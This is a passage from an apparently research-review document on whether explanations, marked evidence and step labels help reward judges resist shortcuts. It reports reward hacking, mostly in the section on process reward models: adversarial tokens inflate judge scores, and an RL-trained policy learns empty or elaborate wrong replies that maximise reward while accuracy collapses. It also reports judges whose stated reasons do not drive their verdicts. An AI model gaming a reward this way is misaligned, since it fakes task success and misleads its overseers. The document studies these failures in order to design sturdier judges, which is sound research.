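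Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, show how large the advantage of feature feedback over labels can be. In their extreme case, each input is an endless list of yes-or-no features, and the correct label is the value of one feature unknown to the learner. With labels alone, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. With feature feedback, the learner answers "no" and cites an example whose features are all "no". At its first mistake, the teacher names the deciding feature, and the learner never errs again. The number of mistakes from labels alone is unlimited only because the list of features is endless. With a million features, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

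In this protocol, however, the teacher gives a reason only after a mistake. In the worked example, every judge with b above −1 is right on all the training data, so the teacher would never mention s. The protocol can remove a shortcut only if the examples include outputs on which the shortcut fails. For a learned judge, such outputs would most naturally come from the search itself.

The protocol also assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes, so every label must be correct and every feature must separate the two groups. Completeness matters less because each reply has to resolve only one confusion.

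### Reasons as limits on the judge

An annotator can also state in advance how a judge should behave. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats an explanation as a property of the model at a given input, and a reason as a limit on that property. The paper analyses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input feature changes. "Length should hardly matter" becomes a small upper limit on the gradient with respect to length. Training then looks for the model that best fits the labels among those that stay within these limits on a sample of explained inputs.

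Their main theorem bounds the error of the resulting model by the sum of three terms:

- the error of the best model that respects the limits,
- twice the Rademacher complexity of the permitted models, a measure of how well they could fit random labels,
- a sampling term that shrinks as the number of labels n grows.

Tighter limits leave fewer models, which lowers the complexity, but they may exclude the best model and so raise the first term. The theorem therefore doesn't require the reasons to be exactly true. In the worked example, "ignore s" excludes the ideal judge and lowers the best of 16 by 0.2 points, which is a small loss for protection against b = 3. The reasons don't have to be complete either, since each limit reduces the set of permitted models by itself.

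For linear models, the gain is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 100 features, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the reasons fix the direction of the model's weights to within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Pukdee and colleagues' formula then cuts the usual complexity bound to 21 per cent. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, about 1/22 as many labels would give the same guarantee.

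A linear judge has the same gradient everywhere, so one correct limit on one example fixes b for all outputs. A neural network's gradient can vary between inputs, so a limit on one example may not hold for others. The theorem for networks with one hidden layer assumes that the limit holds almost everywhere and that the data reach every region into which the hidden units divide the input space. Training data in which s always equals q lie on a single line and miss most of those regions. A network could respond weakly to s along that line and strongly elsewhere, where a search would explore. The general theorem has the same gap, because it guarantees only that the model will satisfy the limits on average for new inputs from the training distribution.

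Pukdee and colleagues also tested imperfect reasons on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews. They took the gradients from simple keyword rules, such as one that treats "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their method beat training without the reasons at most of the label counts they tried, and its advantage was clearest when labels were few. These tests measured ordinary accuracy, so they support the claim about needing fewer labels but don't show whether reasons improve resistance to search.

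### Reasons as recorded steps

A reason can also be a record of the steps that led to the verdict, usually called a chain of thought. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, model a system that repeatedly applies the same function, which takes the text so far and adds one token. After T steps, the last token is the answer. In training, some learners see only the question and the answer, while others also see every token in between. Both are tested on the answer alone.

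If d is the VC dimension of the possible functions, the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone grows at most in proportion to d × T, and for some classes of function no method can do better. With the full chain, the number grows at most in proportion to d × log T. For d = 100 and T = 1,000, these bounds are 100,000 and about 700 examples, ignoring constants and the dependence on accuracy. The chain helps because it splits one hard problem into T easy ones, each an example of the same function.

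Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that the number of examples needed with full chains does not depend on T. With answers only, that number can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class of functions. Their bound contained an extra factor that can be very large. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removed the factor, but with a learner too slow to run in practice. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same optimum for two-token alphabets with a simple method, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token.

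All these results assume that every chain is true and complete. Some function in the class must produce every token of every training chain. For a judge, the rationale would have to record in full the computation that determines the verdict. An annotator who forms an impression and then writes two sentences to justify it provides something much weaker.

Like the guarantees for SVM+, the bounds concern average error on the training distribution. They also do not measure how much information any particular reason provides. If the function class is finite, Joshi and colleagues' bound is the same with and without the chain.

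Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the content of the reasons directly. Consider all judges in a class whose verdicts are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. For each, take the probability that it matches the true judge in both verdict and reason on a random input. The information I is −log of the largest such probability. If the class contains H judges, then

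(log H + log(1/δ)) / I

explained examples are enough to eliminate every bad judge, with a probability of failure of at most δ. Without reasons, ε takes the place of I in the formula. I is never smaller than ε and can be much larger, because two judges that rarely disagree in their verdicts may often differ in their reasons.

Simulations supported the formula. In one, the learner had to learn a small machine that reads ten symbols and accepts or rejects them, and the reason given with each label was the sequence of states the machine passed through. The formula predicted that one explained example would be worth about 600 labelled ones, and the measured gain was between 100 and 1,000 times. In another, where each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, the formula predicted a sixfold gain and the simulation found a roughly fivefold one. Incomplete reasons were also useful,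 since the first few states alone gave the learner most of the information.

An extension of the formula to changed distributions counts a judge as bad if its verdicts fail on the new distribution, but still calculates I from the training data. With labels alone, a judge that uses the shortcut matches every training verdict. The probability of a match is therefore 1, so I is 0 and no number of labels is enough to rule it out.

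Suppose that every bad judge would give a wrong reason on at least a share p of the training inputs. Then I is at least −log(1 − p). With 1,000 candidate judges and δ = 5 per cent, the formula requires 15 explained examples if p is 50 per cent, 94 if p is 10 per cent and 986 if p is 1 per cent. If p is zero, reasons are as useless as labels. A reason thus rules out a shortcut when a judge relying on the shortcut would have to give a different reason for at least one training input.

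The proof only requires that the set of bad judges is fixed before the training data are drawn. The numbers would therefore be the same if "bad" meant that a judge selects harmful outputs in a best-of-16 search, so the result is stronger than a guarantee about average error if its assumptions hold.

Altabaa and colleagues prove that records of a state machine's states on short random inputs can identify every transition, so the learner is then correct on inputs of any length. These records, which serve as the reasons, describe the machine's whole mechanism.

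### Where the argument breaks down

**The reason may be wrong.** An annotator who praises the longer answer as "more detailed" may raise b from 1 to 3 and turn a useful judge into a harmful one. Altabaa and colleagues' basic method discards every judge that contradicts any training example, so a single false reason eliminates the true judge. They also describe a case in which training with reasons is worse than training without them, because some judge in the class gives every verdict correctly but none can reproduce any of the reasons. If training counts an example as correct only when both the verdict and the reason match, every judge fails every example and training cannot choose among them. Requiring a judge to match free-text critiques word for word could have this effect.

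*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows the teacher to err on up to k examples, called exceptions. Its algorithm changes a rule only after enough mistakes point to the same feature, and it deletes rules that grow too long. With 10 groups, 5 exceptions and 1,000 features, simply treating each exception as a correct group of its own could raise the bound on the learner's mistakes from 100 to about 25 million. The algorithm's bound is 375 if at most one exception supports any given wrong distinction, and 915 if all five can support the same one. The bound is therefore higher when all annotators share a misconception than when their errors are scattered.

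Bar Oz and colleagues find that, in the general setting, learners can tolerate errors much less well when they learn from reasons than when they learn from labels alone. If the best learner solves a problem with 10 mistakes when the teacher is perfect, and the teacher instead errs in 100 rounds, a simple algorithm makes at most 1,110 mistakes. For some such problems, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than 908. On a label-only problem of the same difficulty with 100 wrong labels, the learner makes 100 mistakes plus a constant multiple of about 42. The hard problems are artificial: each reason is like one part of a secret that can't be read until the learner has collected every part. Learners can tolerate errors much better on other problems, and what makes the difference is an open question.

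The reason may omit the shortcut. Suppose the worked example has a second harmful feature t, so that the true value is q − 0.5s − 0.4t, and all three features are equal in training. An annotator notices s and removes it completely from the judge's score, but the judge still scores q + 3t, because limiting the weight on s doesn't limit the weight on t. The best of 16 by this score then has an expected true value of −0.11, which is lower than that of a random pick.

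Annotators can find more shortcuts if they inspect the trained model first. Wang and Culotta trained an ordinary classifier, listed the words it weighted most heavily, and asked two people which were genuine evidence. The two agreed on 96 per cent of the words. A second model trained on 200 to 300 such judgements learned to recognize spurious words with moderate to high accuracy. The method depends on features that a person can read off a list, such as words, and a reward model's response to tone or format is harder to list.

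**The judge may state the reason without using it.** Altabaa and colleagues cover this possibility with a class of judges in which any way of producing reasons can be combined with any way of producing verdicts. Such a class includes a judge that always gives the correct reason but bases its verdict on length. Its reasons and verdicts match every training example, so p is zero and the reasons add no information. Their guarantee therefore depends on the class itself linking the reason to the verdict. A small state machine has this link because its verdict is its final state. A large language model could produce the two separately, and experiments have found judges whose stated reasons do not determine their verdicts. Limits on the gradient avoid this problem because they act on the score rather than on what the judge writes, but they apply only to properties that can be written as a limit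 on the model.

**The search may find a feature that no explanation mentions.** The gibberish that fooled reward models is the clearest case, since nobody explaining a label on an ordinary response would mention it. A general statement that only correctness counts would cover such strings in principle, but training would still have to make the judge apply it to inputs that are not in the data.

Feature feedback handles new features best, because its bound holds even when their number is unlimited and an adversary chooses the examples. It requires someone to examine the optimized outputs and explain each failure, and the number of explanations grows with the variety of exploits. If a policy produces 10 new kinds of bad output and each forms its own group, a problem with 10 groups becomes one with 20, and the bound rises from 100 mistakes to 400.

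## Does marking the evidence behind a label stop a classifier from using shortcuts?

An annotator can give a reason by pointing at it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the passages that justified the label of each film review. From each review x they built contrast examples v by removing highlighted words. Their classifier was an SVM, and training required it to be less sure of the label once the evidence was gone:

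y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here y is the label (+1 or −1), μ is the required drop in the score and ξ is a slack variable. If the features are word counts, every word outside the highlights appears in both x and v and cancels out. The constraint therefore raises the weights of highlighted words but doesn't limit the weight of Steven Spielberg's name. The highlights improved accuracy, but they could only weaken a shortcut indirectly, by giving the classifier better evidence to rely on. An annotator can exclude the shortcut directly by marking what should not count.

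### Penalizing a marked shortcut

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such marks into a penalty that works for any neural network. The annotator sets A = 1 for each input feature that should be irrelevant to an example and A = 0 elsewhere. Training minimizes the sum of three terms, where n runs over examples, d over input features, k over classes and i over the network's weights θ:

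right answers: −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ)

right reasons: λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p(k | xₙ)]²

small weights: λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the last is a common way to reduce overfitting. The middle term takes the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each marked feature and penalizes its square. For a two-class judge that gives length a weight of b, this gradient is (1 − 2p)b, where p is the probability of the first class. With b = 2 and p = 0.95, its square is 3.2. For confident verdicts, the gradient is zero only if b is zero. Ross and his co-authors penalized irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant feature should be.

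The main test used images of handwritten digits with a grey square added in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network that scored 96 per cent on the normal test images scored 55 per cent on these. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored its normal accuracy. In another test, on artificial images that two different rules could classify perfectly, the network always learned the same rule until the marks excluded it. Switching rules took about 1,000 marked examples, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

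The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose. Developers normally tune such settings on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it will score better. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. They also tried a version without annotators, which trains a model, marks whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, and trains another. One round was enough to stop the model from relying on the grey squares, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting models relies on the right features.

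### A small gradient does not mean a small effect

The main objection to this method is the weakness of gradient limits noted earlier: they hold only close to the examples on which training imposes them. Suppose every training response is a whole number of units long, and a judge adds the following amount to its score for a response of length L:

L − sin(2πL)/2π

The gradient of this function is 1 − cos(2πL), which is zero at every whole number. The judge incurs no penalty on any training example, yet padding a response from one unit to five raises its score by four points.

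Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a version of this objection for Gaussian processes, a family of flexible statistical models. Even if the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature still changes the prediction unless the whole model is very smooth. Forcing the model to be smooth is possible, but it also weakens the model's response to features that matter.

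Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the verdict to stay right. With m for the marks and ℓ for the classification loss, each example contributes

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y), with every entry of ε between −κ and κ

Computing the maximum takes a small search for the change that does the most damage. For the judge above, changing the length by half a unit moves the score by half a point, so this training would detect the dependence that the gradient penalty missed.

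Heo and colleagues compared the methods on a harder version of the digit test, in which the misleading part fills half the image, and on photographs of plant leaves and skin lesions with known shortcuts. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for the group of images classified least accurately, such as harmless lesions photographed without the coloured patch that often accompanies them.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
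|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The gradient penalty therefore helped in each case, but on the harder digits it fell far short of the full recovery of 2017. It raised accuracy on harmless skin lesions without a patch from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy on cancerous ones from 79.6 to 63.2 per cent. With the two methods combined, accuracy on cancerous lesions fell less, to 70.4 per cent.

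Perturbation becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. Heo and colleagues work out a linear case with one relevant but noisy feature and D irrelevant features that each reveal the answer, using random changes instead of worst-case ones. The relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D), where K is larger when the feature is less noisy. With K = 10, the weight is one half for 10 irrelevant features and 1 per cent for 990. A written response can vary in far more irrelevant ways than that.

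All these experiments also began with a shortcut the researchers already knew. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to find possible shortcuts automatically. The method lists the words that receive the most attention from a classifier, keeps those that matter in one dataset but not in another, and replaces each with a synonym. If the verdict changes when "bread" becomes "loaf", it probably depended on a shortcut. Like the word-list method described earlier, this method finds only single words.

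### Directing attention to the marked words

With text, researchers have more often marked the relevant words. They usually apply a training loss to the language model's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the model's internal summary of the input. These weights sum to one, so a loss that raises them on marked words lowers them on the rest.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) tested this in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, using a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models often learn to guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Annotators had highlighted words and written short explanations for about 550,000 pairs. If the first sentence has a dog swimming and the second has a dog sleeping in bed, the explanation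 that a dog cannot sleep while it swims marks "dog" in both sentences, "swims" and "sleeping". Each of these four words gets a target attention weight of one quarter. For a few of the model's attention heads, training adds the squared difference between the actual and target weights to the classification loss.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent over 25 training runs of BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters.

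| Test set | Labels only | With marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Same source, pairs that the second sentence alone does not give away | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| Other kinds of text (two sets, averaged) | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| Pairs on which simple cues from word order and overlap fail | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models | 31.8 | 31.4 |

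Stacey and colleagues also ran the control that critics of privileged information ask for. When they shuffled the target weights among the words, accuracy fell slightly below that of training on labels alone, so the gains came from the content of the marks. Most earlier attempts to use the same explanations had models generate or retrieve free-text reasons and found no improvement, so this was an advance. But the gains are small. The gain on misleading word order is not significant after correcting for testing seven datasets, and a stronger model gained only 0.1 points on the original test set. The test in the last row comes closest to a search for the judge's errors, and the marks made no significant difference there.

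One reason may be that attention only loosely measures what information a model uses. By the last layer, the representation of each word contains information from its neighbours, so a model can put all its attention on "swims" and still use a cue from elsewhere in the sentence.

Hate speech classifiers often treat any mention of a frequently attacked group as a sign of abuse, and attention training has also been used against this shortcut. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 social media posts. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, named the group it targeted and, if it was abusive, highlighted the words that justified the label. On average, they highlighted between five and six of a post's 23 words. The model was trained to match its attention to the average of the annotators' highlights, or to spread it equally over every word if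 the post was normal.

Mathew and his co-authors measured bias in two ways. The first is how well a classifier separates abusive from normal posts among those that mention a given group. The second is how well it separates normal posts that mention the group from abusive posts that do not, a score that falls when the classifier mistakes the group's name for abuse. They report that models trained with the highlights showed less of this bias. The result is encouraging because nobody had marked the group names as irrelevant. The words that annotators highlighted most often included neutral names of groups, such as "white", as well as slurs, so some of the highlights may have increased the bias.

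Later work on the same data casts doubt on the labels used to measure accuracy. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) trained another model to match the highlights, and the model disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed these cases and judged 335 of them problematic, for instance because a post labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group. They did not review the posts on which model and label agreed, so the overall error rate is unknown. Still, with labels this unreliable, a small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

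### Contrasting evidence

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) used changes that reverse the label, whereas the contrast examples of 2007 only had to make the classifier less certain. The task was to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. The researchers collected over 100,000 edits that changed a fact, such as a sales figure rising from 4.7 to 5.3 million, and annotators wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. Together with edits that annotators made up, this gave more than 400,000 pairs of a claim and a sentence. Because the two versions of a sentence are nearly identical and are judged against the same claim, a classifier can get both right only by using the words that differ.

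A classifier trained on an earlier dataset changed its verdict in only 56 per cent of cases when the evidence changed. Adding the contrasting pairs raised this to 86 per cent. In a larger classifier, the pairs raised accuracy from 73 to 81 per cent on claims that other research teams had written to break such systems, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary test set by only 0.4 points. More data alone does not explain the gain, because adding a large general dataset in place of the pairs lowered accuracy on those claims to 70 per cent. When the training set was fixed at 100,000 examples, accuracy on those claims rose steadily with the share of contrasting pairs.

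Of the methods tried on text, this method has the best results on examples that people designed to cause errors, but annotators had to examine about 300,000 edited sentences. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a method for sentiment that needs less human work. A person named about 50 words that actually convey sentiment, and a program replaced them with their opposites and reversed the labels. The resulting classifier was about as accurate as one trained with 1,700 reviews rewritten by hand. Sentiment is unusual in that single words often decide the label, and this result doesn't show whether altered pairs work as well for reward models.

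### Attacks on models that extract the evidence first

A stricter design gives the classifier only the evidence. One component selects sentences or words from the input, and a second predicts the label from that selection alone. In principle, such a model can ignore any distracting text by not selecting it.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting a misleading sentence into each test input. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, they added to the evidence that Jason Bourne was unmarried. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack, for models trained with and without marked evidence. (For the last task it gives a similar score for the overlap with the right answer, and the marked evidence is simply the sentence that contains it.)

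| Model | Fact checking | Yes/no questions | Finding an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no marks | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Reads everything, marks | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Extracts first, no marks | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Extracts first, marks | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the extracting models lost more accuracy under attack when they had been trained with marks. On fact checking, the models lost 8.8 points with marks and 5.2 without. Much of this difference arises because the marks raised accuracy on ordinary inputs. Under attack, the models were about equally accurate with and without marks on all three tasks.

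The text the models selected shows why. When the misleading sentence came first in a fact-checking passage, the model trained with marks selected it 88 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the model trained without them. It had learned what evidence usually looks like, and the misleading sentence resembled it. Extraction can also make a model more vulnerable. On hotel reviews, the attack lowered accuracy from 94 to 59 per cent for an extracting model and from 99.5 to 79 per cent for one that read everything. The extracting model selected the words "clean" and "dirty" almost every time, although the inserted sentence was about a car.

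Marking text that is not evidence worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random encyclopedia sentences into each training passage and trained the extractor not to select them. On fact checking, the drop in performance under attack shrank from 8.8 to 3.9 points for the model with human marks and from 5.2 to 0.6 for the one without. Although the random sentences were unrelated to the topic, the models also learned to ignore distractors written for the specific claim.

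*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) confirms the weakness with attacks that search for trigger words. The triggers changed which words a model selected as evidence even when its verdict stayed the same. Neither training with human marks nor training that made the verdicts more robust prevented this. Chen and colleagues had left out such searches because they expected them to break every model they tested.

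### Marking the faulty step

The natural thing to mark in a worked solution is the step that goes wrong. A process reward model is a judge trained on labels for individual steps. As described in *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, it scores each step, and a simple rule combines the scores into one. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer was right, so it can learn to approve faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

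Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used best-of-N selection to compare a judge trained on labelled steps with one trained on final answers. Annotators had labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. With N = 1,860, the step-trained judge selected a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the judge trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for taking the most common answer. The step-trained judge's advantage grew with N, as one would expect if it had fewer errors for selection to exploit.

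The two judges had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the team ran a second, smaller comparison. They used the large step-trained judge instead of annotators to label the same solutions in both ways, and training on step labels still gave better selection. This is the clearest case in which marking the evidence improved a judge's performance under search.

The search was mild, however. Picking the best of 1,860 candidates amounts to 6.5 nats of optimization pressure, and all the candidates were ordinary attempts at the problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) put newer process reward models under stronger pressure. They tested two sizes of Skywork, a model that estimates at each step the chance of eventual success, and a Qwen model that looks for the first wrong step. They conclude that such judges detect fluency rather than verify reasoning.

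Their first experiment, which involved no search, only partly supports this. The table shows how much the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed on average when they altered the input.

| Alteration | Qwen (7 billion parameters) | Skywork (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
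| Question replaced with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either judge's scores, which suggests that step-level training has reduced the old bias towards length. Wrong numbers and false assumptions strongly affected Qwen's scores, which would not happen with a pure fluency detector. They had a much weaker effect on Skywork's. The results for replaced questions are inconsistent, because the study's text describes Skywork as the judge that detects the mismatch, while these averages show a larger drop for Qwen. Deleting the question had little effect, which agrees with the earlier finding that reward models track a solution's consistency more than its fit to the problem.

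In the second experiment, an optimizer with access to the judge's gradients searched for 100 tokens to add to flawed solutions. On eight new problems, the tokens raised the score of the smallest Skywork model (1.5 billion parameters) from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as Qwen resisting the attack, but the optimizer may have failed, since even on the problems it trained on, the best score it found was lower than the score without added tokens.

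Tiwari and colleagues did exploit Qwen with reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the judge's score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the score reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to reply to every problem with one sentence announcing that it would solve it step by step. Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, and a reply with no mathematical claims has no wrong step. When trained against the small Skywork model, the policy instead learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, which raised the score from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent.

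To find out what Skywork was rewarding, they rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy averaged 0.25, so 43 per cent of the gain from training depended on style. The other 57 per cent remained after rephrasing, but accuracy on the training problems was so low that this part did not reflect correct solutions either.

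The empty reply shows why best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning can lead to such different conclusions about the same kind of judge. If a policy produced that reply once in a million attempts, best-of-1,860 would encounter it for about 0.2 per cent of problems. Reinforcement learning makes a high-scoring reply more likely each time it occurs, until the policy produces only that reply. The step labels correctly identified errors, but nobody had marked a missing solution as one. Tiwari and colleagues recommend also checking the final answer, which would give the empty reply no credit.

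The experiment was a hard test for any judge because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at first, which left few correct solutions to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues showed that step-level judges can fail completely under reinforcement learning. But they did not train a policy against a judge that had learned from final answers alone, so their results don't show whether step labels make judges fail later or less often.

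## Does learning to write reasons make a classifier less dependent on shortcuts?

A written reason, unlike a mark on the text, can identify something missing, such as a solution that a reply announces but never gives. Researchers call a model self-rationalizing if it writes a reason along with its verdict. Such a model might learn the grounds for the labels and stop relying on shortcuts, or it might keep using shortcuts while learning to write good reasons. Which can happen depends partly on whether the model writes the verdict or the reason first.

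### Three ways to train on written reasons

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. For an input x, a verdict y and a reason r, the two possible orders give these probabilities:

label then reason: P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

reason then label: P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

If a classifier writes its label first, the reason that follows cannot change it. Reasons can then affect labels only through training, because the same weights produce both. If the reason comes first, it can improve or worsen the label. Suppose a classifier is right 88 per cent of the time when it answers directly, 95 per cent after a good reason and 40 per cent after a bad one. Writing the reason first then helps only if more than about 87 per cent of its reasons are good.

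The third design drops the reason in use. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained small models on two separate tasks, giving the label and giving the reason, with a marker at the start of the input to select the task. Training minimizes

loss(label) + λ × loss(reason)

and the finished model only ever gives labels. As in the label-first design, the reason has no influence on the verdict in use. A language model with 540 billion parameters wrote the reasons, and the classifier had 220 million. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

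| Training | Language inference | Inference pairs written to fool models | Commonsense questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Reason then label | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Reason as a second task | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |

The largest gain was six points, on the adversarial pairs. But the classifier had trained on pairs of the same kind, so the gain shows better learning of hard examples, not resistance to unfamiliar ones. On ordinary language inference, training on an eighth of the data with reasons gave better results than training on all of it with labels alone, which fits the theoretical prediction that explanations reduce the number of labels needed.

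Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, examined what the small model learns from the reasons. They trained three models of up to about two billion parameters on three sets of commonsense questions. They varied the order of label and reason, and also shuffled the words within each reason. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, accuracy was 64.9 per cent with labels only. The table shows the average accuracies with reasons added.

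| Reasons used in training | Reason before label | Reason after label |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Words in random order | 32.7 | 72.0 |

When the model writes its reason after the label, the grammar and logic of the training reasons hardly matter. Keeping only a few key words from each reason worked about as well as keeping all of it, so the reason seems to act as a list of relevant words, much like the highlighted evidence in earlier experiments. If the model writes the reason first, it has to produce something coherent before it can answer, and training it on scrambled reasons ruins its answers.

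These experiments measured only ordinary accuracy, so they do not show whether reasons reduce reliance on shortcuts.

### A direct test on shortcuts

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained over 700 models to test whether learning to write reasons reduces reliance on shortcuts. They used two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The tasks were language inference, with 1,000 to 100,000 training examples, and multiple-choice commonsense questions, with 1,000 to 7,598. Each example appeared in training twice, once with the label alone and once with the label followed by a human-written reason.

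To build the tests, the researchers looked for features that correlated with the labels in the training data. In language inference, "sleeping" and "nobody" were associated with contradiction, and heavy overlap between the two sentences was associated with implication. In the commonsense questions, an answer choice containing "fountain" was unusually likely to be correct. The "hard" subset of the test data contains examples in which such features point to a wrong answer, and the "easy" subset contains examples in which they point to the right one. A large gap in accuracy between the subsets suggests that a model relies on the shortcuts. For language inference, the researchers also used two challenge sets from other groups and a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence alone does not reveal the label.

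The table gives results for the larger BART model after training on 1,000 language-inference pairs. The last column shows a control in which each pair received a reason written for a different pair. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Labels only | Change with reasons | Change with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
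| Pairs edited by people to change the label | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Pairs on which word order and overlap mislead | 50.2 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Pairs not given away by the second sentence | 73.7 | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Hard subset | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Gap between easy and hard subsets | 14.7 | −2.0 | +4.2 |

The control rules out the possibility that writing any extra text helps by preventing overfitting. The result is also consistent with the later one on scrambled words, because a scrambled reason still contains the right words for its example and a mismatched one does not. However, the gains are small. The change in the gap is about as large as its standard error, and the model was close to guessing on the pairs with misleading word order, with or without reasons.

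The benefit tended to reverse with more data. In language inference, reasons made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training examples were few, but with plentiful examples they lowered accuracy on the hard subsets for all of these models except the larger BART. Reasons hurt the T5 models' performance on examples with misleading word order at every data size, but narrowed the larger T5's gap between easy and hard examples from 5,000 training examples upward. On commonsense questions, reasons generally helped the larger BART and GPT-2 models, while the other models tended to lose robustness with the full training set. Most gains on the hard commonsense questions were no bigger than their standard errors.

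Within each model family, the larger model usually gained more from reasons or lost less. Changes in ordinary accuracy only loosely predicted changes in robustness, with a correlation as low as 0.50 for one measure. A developer who checked only ordinary accuracy could therefore miss a loss of robustness.

The kind of reason also mattered. The commonsense data contain reasons why the right answer is right, reasons why the others are wrong, and paragraphs that combine the two. With 1,000 examples, reasons for the right answer raised the larger BART's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points. Reasons against the wrong answers lowered it by 3.7 points, and the combined paragraphs lowered it by 1.7. Cutting the longer reasons to the same maximum length did not remove the harm. This is a warning for anyone building judges that compare responses, since it is natural to collect critiques of the rejected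 response. The researchers suggest that reasons for the right answer help because they stay closest to the label's topic.

All these models wrote the label before the reasons, so the study measured only how training on reasons affects reliance on shortcuts. It found that the effect is unreliable. It could not test whether a verdict is more robust when the model works out its reasons first.

### When a model can use an explanation

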